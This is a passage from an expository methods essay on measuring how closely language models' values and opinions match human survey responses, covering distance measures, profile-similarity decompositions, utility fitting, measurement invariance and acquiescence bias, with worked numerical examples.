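The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Durmus and colleagues used one minus this distance as the score on GlobalOpinionQA, their set of 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. The Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023) kept the same distance for this dataset, arguing that its answer options generally have no order. However, the options in both sample questions that Durmus and colleagues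 print are ordered from strong agreement to strong disagreement. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of public opinion in Asia, takes the safer approach of also reporting a distance that accounts for order, along with the Hellinger distance.

An example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose 100 people are asked how much they trust the United Nations, and 30 answer "a great deal", 40 "a fair amount", 20 "not much" and 10 "not at all". Model A always answers "a fair amount". Model B, asked many times, gives the four answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. A third respondent picks answers at random.

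| Score | Model A | Model B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same most common answer as the people | 1 | 0 | 0.25 on average |
| Most common answer compared with each person, then averaged | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.60 on average |
| One minus rescaled Wasserstein distance | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| One minus Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Model A scores best on the first two measures and worst on the other two. It gives the answer that suits the most people, but it would represent the population poorly because it never expresses distrust. Model B reproduces the spread of opinion almost exactly, and scores below Model A on the first measure only because its top two answers are in the wrong order. Model B is the better choice for simulating a poll, but the choice is less clear for an assistant that will answer each user once.

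Real models often resemble Model A. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, and it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the United States, 41.2% of people chose the economy, and in Russia 83.08% did. Comparing only the most common answers would probably count the model as a perfect match for the United States.

Rescaling a distance also requires checking its maximum first. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) uses a measure related to the Jensen-Shannon distance to quantify how much a model contradicts itself. With two options, a complete reversal scores about 0.46, and with three the maximum is about 0.56. A reader who assumed a maximum of 1 would mistake a nearly total reversal for a moderate one.

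### Positions on a cultural map

A third approach reduces the answers to a few broad dimensions before measuring distance. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used international survey data to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) places language models on this map.

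The model answers the survey items behind the map, and each coordinate is a weighted sum of its standardised answers:

$$z_k=\sum_j w_{jk}\,\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{s_j},\qquad k=1,2$$

Here $x_j$ is the answer to item $j$, $\mu_j$ and $s_j$ are the average and spread of human answers to it, and $w_{jk}$ is the item's weight on axis $k$. The distance from a country is the length of the straight line between the two points.

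The weights come from human data, so the map shows the differences that matter most among people. That makes it easy to read, but it could miss other ways in which a model might differ from people. A model could give a combination of answers found in no human population, and the weighted sums could still place it next to Sweden. Distances on the map also have no natural maximum, so any conversion to a percentage is arbitrary.

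### Utilities from forced choices

Researchers can also ask a model to choose between options instead of rating them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers asked about a selection and focused on pairs whose ranking was still unclear.

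They presented each pair in both orders, because some models pick "A" (or "B") regardless of content when they have no clear preference. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split. By contrast, Norhashim and Hahn's template always listed the moral action first and counted "yes" as the aligned reply, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%.

To turn choices into numbers, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

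$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts the gap $z$ into a probability. For example, if the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. The means form a vector with one entry per outcome.

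Such a vector is useful only if it predicts choices it was not fitted to. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reuses the method, required 85% accuracy on held-out pairs, and all 28 of its fits passed. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked about all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, ten times each, instead of sampling pairs.

Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the utility vectors of each pair of models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. A model's choices determine only the differences between its utilities, so researchers must decide where to put zero before they compute a cosine. For example, if one model has utilities of 1, 0 and −1 and another has −1, 0 and 1, their preferences are exactly opposite and their cosine is −1. Adding 3 to every utility changes none of the predicted choices but raises the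 cosine to 0.86. Researchers can avoid this problem by subtracting each vector's mean from its utilities first.

This similarity compares models with one another, not with people. When Mazeika and colleagues needed a human reference, they used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate people. The simulated utilities of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. They also simulated a citizens' assembly, with six citizens per question and profiles drawn from census data. The assembly's preferences were thus one model's estimate of what Americans prefer. Training a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on those preferences raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions.

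### What a score of 0.7 is worth

Whether a score of 0.7 is good depends on the measure. One measure compares a single answer with each person's answer in turn. On the United Nations question, random guessing scores 0.60 on average by this measure, and two people drawn at random from the hundred score 0.66 with each other. The best single answer, "A fair amount", scores only 0.77 because the people disagree among themselves. A score of 0.7 is therefore higher than the typical agreement between two people, but on the Wasserstein measure it is worse than random guessing, which scores 0.87.

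One remedy is to rescale the score $s$ between what guessing would achieve and the best score possible:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=\frac{s-s_{\text{guess}}}{s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{guess}}}$$

With single answers, a score of 0.7 is rescaled to 0.6, meaning it is 60% of the way from guessing to the best possible answer. With the Wasserstein score, whose best value is 1, the rescaled value is negative because 0.7 is worse than guessing.

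Other measures give less credit for guessing. Under Norhashim and Hahn's rule, a model that answered by coin toss would score almost zero, because it would hardly ever give the same reply 95 times out of 100. When Mazeika and colleagues tested whether rewording a prompt changed a model's preferences, they included randomly generated utilities as a baseline for the correlations.

The advantage of spreading answers out may have affected published comparisons. Santurkar and colleagues found that ada, an early base model, scored 0.822 with political moderates, while text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, scored 0.705. They concluded that such training had worsened the match with the public. They also noted that text-davinci-003 tended to give only the dominant view of certain groups, such as over 99% approval for Joe Biden. Narrower answers, rather than different opinions,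 could therefore explain part of its lower score.

Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models' scores with agreement between groups of people. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Readers can understand this comparison without knowing what a Wasserstein distance is.

The European scores also need a baseline. On a five-point scale, with respondents spread evenly over the options and gaps between answers divided by the range, random answers would score 0.60 and a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.70. Real respondents are not evenly spread, so these figures are only a rough guide to the reported range of 0.581 to 0.745. Choosing the midpoint is safer because it is at most half the scale away from any respondent's answer, whereas an answer at either end can be the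 full scale away. The three highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large, are also the three models that Wightman and colleagues name as tending towards the middle, so some of their lead may reflect caution more than shared values.

Wightman and colleagues write that a specific score "does not carry much meaning" and put more trust in differences between groups, which stayed stable when they resampled the models' answers. The largest difference was between countries, with agreement highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria. The gap was 0.09, or between a third and a half of a step per question on a five-point scale. The widest gap within any demographic category was 0.051, between religious denominations. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar mix of age, education, religion and other characteristics left the differences between countries mostly intact.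 Answering habits could also produce such gaps, since people who avoid the ends of a scale agree more with a cautious model. The researchers tested this with an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint, and it did not reproduce the main patterns. They acknowledge that such habits may still explain some of the differences, especially for the models that favour the middle.

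## What does a single similarity score hide?

The European scores may reflect how models use a rating scale as well as what they value, and a single number can't separate the two. Profiles can differ in several ways at once, and each formula measures only some of these differences.

### Elevation, scatter and shape

In 1953 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser split the difference between two profiles into elevation, scatter and shape. Let $S_x=\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$ be the scatter of profile $x$, and let $r$ be the profile correlation. The squared Euclidean distance is then the sum of three terms:

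$$d^2=\underbrace{n(\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{elevation}}+\underbrace{(S_x-S_y)^2}_{\text{scatter}}+\underbrace{2S_xS_y(1-r)}_{\text{shape}}$$

Suppose a person rates benevolence 6, security 5, self-direction 3 and power 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table compares these ratings with those of three models and with the same ratings in reverse order.

| Profile | Ratings | Euclidean distance | Profile correlation | Cosine similarity |
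|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.988 |
| Model B | 8, 6, 2, 0 | 3.16 | 1 | 0.958 |
| Model C | 5, 6, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.973 |
| Reversed | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 6.32 | −1 | 0.73 |

Each model differs from the person in only one respect. Model A rates everything three points higher, so its squared distance of 36 comes entirely from elevation. Model B has the person's average but doubles each rating's deviation from it, so its squared distance of 10 comes entirely from scatter. Model C has the person's average and spread but rates security above benevolence and power above self-direction, so its squared distance of 4 comes entirely from shape.

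Euclidean distance ranks C closest and A furthest. Profile correlation ties A and B for first place and puts C last. Cosine similarity ranks them A, C, B from closest to furthest. Choosing a formula means choosing which kind of difference matters. If an assistant often has to trade benevolence against security, C is arguably the worst of the three, because it is the only one that would make the opposite choice from the person. Euclidean distance also gives nearly the same score to model A, which shares all the person's priorities, and the reversed profile, which shares none of them.

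Mean-centring subtracts each profile's average from its entries, which removes elevation. The person's ratings and model A's both become 2, 1, −1 and −2, so the distance between them falls to zero. Model B is still 3.16 away from the person. Correlation also removes scatter, which makes it unstable when a profile is nearly flat. A model that answers 5, 5, 5, 4 has a correlation of 0.73 with the person. If it answers 4, 5, 5, 5 instead, the correlation is −0.73, although only two ratings have changed, by one point each. A completely flat profile has no correlation because the formula divides by zero.

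### Why the reversed profile still scores 0.73

Splitting each profile into its average and its departures from that average shows what cosine similarity measures:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{n\bar{x}\bar{y}+S_xS_yr}{\sqrt{n\bar{x}^2+S_x^2}\,\sqrt{n\bar{y}^2+S_y^2}}$$

For the person and the reversed profile, the first part of the numerator is 64 and the second is −10. The denominator is 74, so the cosine is 54/74, or 0.73. The 64 comes only from both averaging 4 on a scale with no negative numbers, and their complete disagreement about priorities subtracts just 10.

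On any scale that starts at zero or above, the cosine can't be negative, and it gets closer to 1 as the ratings rise. If the researcher had labelled the same scale from −5 to 5, the cosine would be −0.43, even though the person and the model would be the same. Mean-centring each profile first avoids this problem, as it does for utilities, but cosine similarity has other faults when the vectors are learned, such as embeddings.

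Euclidean distance has its own problem with scales, because it has no natural maximum. *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) proposes dividing it by the largest possible distance. In the example, the largest possible distance between any two profiles is 20, and dividing by 20 makes model A 70% similar to the person. But the person's ratings are near the middle of the scale, so no profile can be more than 13.2 away from them. Dividing by 13.2 instead, as Budescu suggests when one profile is the standard for the others, makes model A only 55% similar.

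*A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) collected 88 similarity measures and found 43 that were distinct and usable on its five sets of emotion ratings. Most of the 43 fell into two large groups, one built on differences between ratings and the other on products of ratings. The Pearson correlation behaved like different measures in different datasets, so the paper recommends alternatives such as the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order. That inconsistency doesn't make the Pearson correlation wrong, and results for emotions may not hold for values. It is easier to accept the paper's other suggestion, which is to compute two very different measures when it is unclear which kind of similarity matters and check whether both support the same conclusion.

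### Seventy-five models and an average American

Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, applied the split to a large set of models. They studied the qualities that people and models think an AI system should have, which are not the same as values for living. First they asked 11 models open-ended questions about what it means for an AI to function optimally, and sorted the answers into six themes:

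- ethics and responsibility
- social good
- performance
- adaptive capacity, meaning learning and adjusting over time
- relational integration, meaning building trust with users
- agency, meaning setting and pursuing its own goals

Agency accounted for only 1.65% of the coded statements but was kept as a theme because of its importance in debates about alignment. When 11 models then ranked the themes 20 times each, every model put agency last every time.

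For the comparison with people, 75 models rated two statements per theme from 0 to 10, ten times each. So did 376 US residents recruited online. People answered as users of AI and models answered as AI models, so some of the differences may come from the role and not from the priorities. Lau and colleagues compared each profile with the average human profile, using a score they call profile fidelity:

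$$\text{fidelity}=r\times\frac{1}{1+\text{RMSE}}$$

Here $r$ is the profile correlation, called "shape similarity". RMSE is the root mean squared gap between the two profiles after mean-centring each one, and the fraction containing it is called "distance similarity". A model needs both a similar order and similar-sized differences to score well, but elevation doesn't affect the score.

GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) came first with a fidelity of 0.575, while GPT-5 (2025) scored 0.296. GPT-5 scored higher on shape similarity (0.972 against 0.916) but lower on distance similarity (0.305 against 0.604), because it exaggerated the differences between themes. For example, people rated agency 3.5 points below the average of the other themes, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated it 3.05 points below, and GPT-5 rated it 9.42 points below.

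The same pattern held across the sample. The lowest-scoring quarter of models had an average shape similarity of 0.933 but an average distance similarity of only 0.314. The shape average was lowered by one model with a very unusual profile, Phi4-mini-reasoning. Without it, the average is 0.97, higher than the top-scoring quarter's 0.94. These models differed from people in distance, which correlation alone would not have shown, and the single fidelity score would have hidden how well they did on shape.

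The average ratings show where the differences lie:

| Theme | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive capacity | 7.46 | 9.04 |
| Social good | 7.25 | 9.74 |
| Ethics and responsibility | 6.93 | 9.81 |
| Relational integration | 6.88 | 8.83 |
| Performance | 6.73 | 9.24 |
| Agency | 3.55 | 1.79 |

By Cronbach and Gleser's formula, elevation accounts for 51% of the squared distance between these two columns, scatter for 45% and shape for 4%. These shares fit Lau and colleagues' conclusion that most models reproduced the human ordering and that some overstated it.

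The agreement about order is nearly all agreement about agency. The human and model columns correlate at 0.98, but without the agency row the correlation is 0.04. People ranked adaptive capacity first, while models ranked it fourth. On every trial, four of the models gave 0 to agency and 10 to each of the other five themes. Their shape similarity was still 0.983, even though they expressed no order among those five. The human averages for the five themes lie within three-quarters of a point of one another, so the human order isn't very firm either. The study is good evidence that people and models both rate agency lowest, but weak evidence that they agree about anything else. Even the low agency ratings are partly due to the wording, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge, since one of the two statements was that AI "works toward self-chosen goals beyond its original programming."

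The fidelity score also depends on the units. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 0.469, well above GPT-5. If every rating were divided by ten, so that the scale ran from 0 to 1, Gemma would score 0.77 and GPT-5 0.79. The gaps would shrink while the correlations stayed the same, so GPT-5's better correlation would put it ahead.

### Closer to the average than people are

Of the 75 models, 56 scored higher than the median individual person, whose fidelity to the human average was 0.317. Lau and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are more human than humans. Averaging 376 people cancels out most of their individual peculiarities, and a program that printed the average profile would get a perfect score. Models have an advantage on this measure because they give stereotyped answers that vary little from one trial to the next.

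This advantage may mean little, because a model can match an average closely and still disagree with most of the people included in it, as with the students' average map of moral cases.

Averaging can also make a model look more extreme than it is. Suppose half the population rates agency seven points below the other themes, and the other half rates it the same as the others. The average gap is 3.5 points, although no individual's ratings differ by that amount. A model with a gap of seven points matches half the population but would seem to exaggerate when compared with the average. People in Lau and colleagues' sample disagreed widely about agency (the standard deviation was 2.95 points), so averaging could explain some of the models' apparent exaggeration. Comparing each model with individual people, as Wightman and colleagues did in Europe, would help test this.

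### Why strangers look alike

Averages also matter when comparing two individuals. Most people rate benevolence above power, so two strangers' profiles will usually correlate even if they share nothing distinctive. Psychologists call the shared pattern the normative profile. In *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, Furr (2008) treats its effect on similarity scores as a possible source of confusion, but also as something worth studying. Wood and Furr (2016) describe a version of the problem in which profiles look similar because both are socially desirable.

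The remedy is to subtract the normative profile. If $\mu_i$ is the average rating of value $i$ across a whole sample of people, each person's distinctive profile is

$$x_i^{*}=x_i-\mu_i$$

The researcher then correlates the distinctive profiles. These are also mean-centred, but by subtracting the average of many profiles rather than the average of one profile's entries.

Suppose the population's average ratings of benevolence, security, self-direction and power are 8, 7, 6 and 3. Ana rates them 9, 6, 7 and 2, and Ben rates them 7, 8, 5 and 4. Their profiles correlate at 0.62, which looks like moderate agreement. Subtracting the population averages changes Ana's profile to 1, −1, 1, −1 and Ben's to −1, 1, −1, 1. The correlation is then −1, because Ben rates a value below average whenever Ana rates it above average, and vice versa.

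Suppose a company says that its assistant has adapted to Ana. An assistant that knew nothing about her and gave the population's averages would still correlate with her at 0.94. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* describes the same problem in research on first impressions, where someone who knows only what people are typically like can seem to judge a stranger accurately. Subtracting the population's averages leaves the generic assistant with a profile of all zeros, which has no correlation with Ana's distinctive profile. That is the right result, because the assistant has learned nothing specific to her.

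The right average to subtract can depend on the group. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracted separate averages for men and women because their typical profiles can differ. An assistant's users might need separate averages by country for the same reason. Another approach leaves the profiles unchanged and compares their similarity with that of randomly matched people. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* compared real families with 1,000 datasets in which each child was assigned random parents from other families. A developer could likewise check whether an assistant's values are closer to its own user's than to those of other users picked at random.

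Subtracting the normative profile changes correlations and cosines but not Euclidean distance, because subtracting the same numbers from both profiles leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* keeps Euclidean distance and accounts for the shared pattern by including the profiles' positivity as a separate predictor of how satisfied couples are.

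Whether to subtract the normative profile depends on the question. It should be kept when testing whether a model shares the priorities that most people have in common, since the profile consists of those priorities, and removed when testing whether the model fits one person or culture. A raw correlation of 0.9 could be evidence that a model shares the common priorities without being evidence that it fits a particular person or culture.

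### Edwards's case against fit scores

Organisational psychologists argued about similar scores long before language models existed. To test whether employees do better when their values match their employer's, they used the distance between the two value profiles to predict outcomes such as job satisfaction. Jeffrey Edwards, a management researcher and persistent critic of this practice, argues in *Ten Difference Score Myths* (2001) that a difference score contains untested assumptions about how the two profiles affect the outcome.

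A score built from squared gaps hides the direction of a mismatch, because the squared gap is the same whether an employer offers too little of something or too much. It also hides how much each side cares, since a gap of zero could mean that both care intensely or that neither cares at all.

A single score also hides how the values are weighted. Adding up squared gaps gives equal gaps the same weight, whichever values they are in. But values on which people's ratings vary widely can dominate the total, and if two items overlap, the total counts much the same gap twice.

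Smaller errors on some values can also offset a larger error on another. Model C in the first example is one point off on all four values and has a distance of 2. A model that matched the person exactly on three values and missed power by two points would have the same distance. Some researchers add up signed gaps to preserve direction, but then model C's gaps of −1, 1, −1 and 1 sum to zero.

Asking people directly how well something matches what they want doesn't solve this. Edwards reanalysed a study in which people reported, for each of 13 job features, how much they had, how much they wanted, and how large the gap was. If people had simply subtracted, the first two answers would have predicted the third almost perfectly, but they explained a median of 28% of its variation. So a survey that asks users whether an assistant "shares their values" may measure something useful, but probably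 not the distance between two value profiles.

### Polynomial regression

Edwards's alternative is to keep both ratings and let the data show how they combine. Let $X$ be a user's rating of one value, $Y$ the assistant's rating of it, and $Z$ an outcome such as the user's satisfaction. A researcher who predicts satisfaction from the squared gap is assuming that

$$Z=b_0+c(X-Y)^2+e=b_0+cX^2-2cXY+cY^2+e$$

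where $c$ is negative if mismatch lowers satisfaction and $e$ is error. Polynomial regression estimates the general form of this equation:

$$Z=b_0+b_1X+b_2Y+b_3X^2+b_4XY+b_5Y^2+e$$

The squared gap is the special case in which $b_1$ and $b_2$ are zero, $b_3$ equals $b_5$, and $b_4$ equals $-2b_3$. The researcher can test whether the estimates follow this pattern. Plotting predicted satisfaction against $X$ and $Y$ gives a surface. If satisfaction depends only on how closely $X$ and $Y$ match, the surface has a level ridge along the line where $X$ equals $Y$ and falls away equally on both sides. If the ridge lies to one side of that line, users are happiest with an assistant whose ratings differ from theirs, for example one that rates power somewhat lower than they do.

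Many studies found that workers are more satisfied when a job meets their expectations, but these studies used the difference between experience and expectation as the predictor. Studies using polynomial regression found that satisfaction depended on the experience, whatever people had expected. An alignment score could mislead in the same way. If users prefer benevolent assistants regardless of their own values, and most users rate benevolence highly, closeness to the user's values will predict satisfaction even if closeness has no effect of its own.

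Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, reports that removing the hidden assumptions nearly tripled the explained variation in job satisfaction in one analysis. The explained variation more than doubled in a reanalysis of a well-known study of strain at work. These figures somewhat overstate the gain, because an equation with more free coefficients always explains at least as much of the variation in the data it was fitted to. The assumptions also usually failed when researchers tested them directly, which is more convincing evidence against them.

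### What defenders of profile scores reply

John Tisak and Carlla Smith, who debated Edwards in 1994, argued that researchers should judge the faults of difference scores case by case. They also argued that a difference can be a concept in its own right, as when the conflict between what an employee and a supervisor think a job involves is distinct from either person's opinion. Other critics complained that researchers who use polynomial regression fit a surface to the data first and find a theory to explain it afterward.

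Edwards replies that the two ratings determine the difference, so it adds no information to them. He also points out that testing an assumption relies on theory at least as much as taking it for granted does. His argument is persuasive for predicting an outcome, because the equation with the difference score is a restricted version of his own.

However, his method needs five coefficients for each value, or 50 for Schwartz's ten basic values and 95 for the refined 19. Edwards concedes that this takes large samples and suggests combining related values first. Seventy-five models would be too few to estimate even the 30 coefficients for Lau and colleagues' six themes with any confidence. The method also assumes that the ratings contain no measurement error, as Edwards acknowledges in *Latent variable modeling in congruence research* (2009). *Modeling congruence in organizational research with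 latent moderated structural equations* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) attributes some of the conflicting results in this field to measurement error and to predictors that overlap too much.

More basically, regression needs an outcome to predict, and most alignment studies have none. They report only how close a model is to people. A profile score can still be a reasonable description of that closeness if readers know which differences it counts. *Personality-based profile matching in personnel selection*, a 2013 study of hiring, is similarly practical. It recommends regression, but advises employers who insist on matching profiles to use a similarity index instead of requiring each trait to fall within a desired band.

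Edwards would still object that overall similarity may not be a single thing. He follows Cronbach and Gleser in holding that two profiles are similar only in some particular respect, much as Shrader-Frechette argued about moral cases. High reliability doesn't answer this objection, because a score can be fairly repeatable even when its parts have little in common. Edwards calculates that adding up ten squared gaps, each with a reliability of only 0.50 and correlated with one another at just 0.10, gives a total with a reliability of 0.74. Listing the signed gap for each value avoids the problem and needs neither an outcome nor a large number of models.

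## Do questionnaires measure the same thing in people and in models?

Even a list of signed gaps, one for each value, assumes that a 5 from a model means the same as a 5 from a person, and no distance formula can check this. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model taking a personality test to a robot arm wearing a heart-rate monitor. The monitor may show a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists face a milder form of this problem when they use the same questionnaire in different countries or age groups, and they have a standard way to test for it.

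### Intercepts and loadings

The test starts from the factor model, which splits the answer to a question into three parts:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, and $\xi$ is the trait, such as how much the respondent values security. The loading, $\lambda_i$, is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept, $\alpha_i$, is the expected answer from a respondent whose trait is zero, so items that are easy to agree with have high intercepts. The error, $\varepsilon_i$, covers everything else that affects the answer. Researchers estimate the loadings by factor analysis, which uses the correlations between answers across many respondents.

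A questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for it in steps:

| Level | What must match in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Whether both groups have the same traits |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each group, and how traits relate to one another |
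| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores, and so the distance between a model and a person |

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports a partial pass for a scale tested on men and women simulated by a language model. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, the scale scored 0.954 when only the grouping of items had to match between the sexes, 0.953 when the loadings also had to match, but only 0.932 when the intercepts had to match too. The simulated men and women apparently answered some items differently even at the same level of the trait, so a difference between their average scores is hard to interpret.

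Measuring the distance between models and people in one space, as Zhang and colleagues did with 106 models, requires scalar invariance, which means that each item has the same intercept and loading for both groups. Suppose that a trait runs from 0 to 4 and that, for people, an item has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 1. A person at 2 then answers 3. A model that is also at 2, but has an intercept of 2, answers 4 and so seems to differ from the person. Another model is at 4, the maximum, and has an intercept of 1 but a loading of only 0.5. It answers 3 and so seems to match the person.

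*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of different countries with survey data on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals were all close together, near the middle of almost every scale, which resembles a low loading. A model like this will match a country with middling values and miss one with extreme values, regardless of how much it has learned about either.

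Mean-centring each profile solves part of the problem by removing any excess in the intercepts that is the same for every value. But if a model's intercepts are too high for benevolence and too low for power, the profile's shape is wrong and centring can't correct it.

Surveys of people often fail these tests too. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, which found that value scales from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside rich post-industrial democracies. There is evidence of metric invariance for the short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey, but that isn't enough to justify comparing national averages.

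Some survey researchers think the invariance requirement is too strict. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute. Christian Welzel, a co-creator of the cultural map, is a prominent critic of strict invariance, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts conclusions. Critics could fairly object to holding models to a standard that people fail, but a failure among people makes alignment scores harder to interpret, because the human reference is then uncertain too. With people, researchers can at least check a national score against other facts about the country, such as its laws. Whether a model's scores predict its conduct is a separate question with its own evidence.

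### A model that agrees with everything

Many questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. Suppose one item reads "Living somewhere safe is important to me" and its reverse reads "I don't mind living somewhere dangerous". The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a model answers 5 to both. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts the second answer from 6, which turns the 5 into a 1.

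| Items used | Model's score | Distance from a person at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positively worded item only | 5 | 2 |
| Both items | 3 | 0 |
| Reverse-keyed item only | 1 | 2 |

A model that gives the same answer to every item seems devoted to safety, average or indifferent to it, depending on which items the researcher chose. The average score, a 3, is no more accurate than the others, because the model's answers contain no information about safety. A person who scores 3 may care moderately about it. Human averages on five-point personality scales tend to be near the middle (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite), so such a model can score much like a person on a balanced questionnaire.

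Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. It is a response bias, which is any tendency to answer according to a question's format instead of its meaning. In the factor model, acquiescence raises the intercepts.

### Separating the trait from the habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much of the variation between models comes from such habits. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 instruction-tuned models (46 open-weight and 10 proprietary) and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire covers the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with roughly equal numbers of positive and reverse-keyed items for each trait.

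Let $\bar{R}_f$ be a respondent's average answer to the positively worded items, $\bar{R}_r$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before flipping, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. The estimates of trait and bias are then

$$\hat\theta=m+\tfrac12(\bar{R}_f-\bar{R}_r),\qquad \hat b=\tfrac12(\bar{R}_f+\bar{R}_r)-m$$

The model that answered 5 to both safety items gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 2. A person who answered 3 to both also gets a trait estimate of 3 but a bias of 0, so the bias distinguishes two respondents with the same trait estimate.

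If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree most with the positive items will agree least with the reversed ones, so the two averages will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Across the five traits, the correlation $\rho$ was between −0.69 and −0.82 among people and between +0.61 and +0.81 among models. The share of the variation due to bias is $(1+\rho)/2$, or 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

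Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but removing them left all the correlations positive (+0.55 to +0.74). Difficulty understanding the word "not" doesn't explain the result either, since the result hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues kept only reversed items without a negation. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight models. Their bias matched the median person's on two traits and was about twice as large on two others.

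The 81–90% figure describes how models differ from one another, not how much of any one model's answer comes from habit. If all the models had nearly the same personality, even small differences in habit would account for most of the variation. The study also covered personality and attitudes to risk, not values. Still, researchers can't separate trait from bias in this way with Schwartz's portrait questionnaires, because they have no reverse-keyed items. For those questionnaires, a uniform habit of agreeing distorts profile correlations less than raw distances, unless the model's answers are so close to the top of the scale that they no longer show which values it ranks higher.

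A standard correction for yes-saying won't work for every model, because the bias can be towards yes or towards no. Meyer and colleagues found both in their sample. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording each question in several ways. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", and others asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes/no question increased the number of answers rejecting the first option by 31% to 203%. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

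The models seem to have rejected the suggested option more often in both the "agree" and "disagree" wordings than in the neutral version. This fits Braun's figures for the "disagree" question better than his own conclusion that models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it implies. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral English version, so to be consistent it should have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. Part of the shift may come from the neutral version, which always listed that option first and may have made models choose it more often. Either way, a small change of format altered the answers, and acquiescence doesn't explain the change.

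### The missing factors

If a questionnaire's items don't group into the same traits for models as for people, even configural invariance fails. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now old. They had each model answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 100 short personas (one included "I love to hike"). The items form five fairly clean groups in human data, but no model's answers produced these groups under any of the prompting methods.

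The fit indices show the same failure, although the human data don't fit perfectly either. When Sühr and colleagues treated each trait as a single factor, fit averaged 0.79 for people and at most 0.78 for GPT-4, both well below the usual standard of 0.95. Splitting each trait into its three intended parts raised the human figure to 0.90 and lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. Adding a factor for yes-saying brought the human figure to about the standard, but the calculation never reached a solution for the models. They therefore couldn't test for metric or scalar invariance, since those tests make sense only when the basic structure fits both groups.

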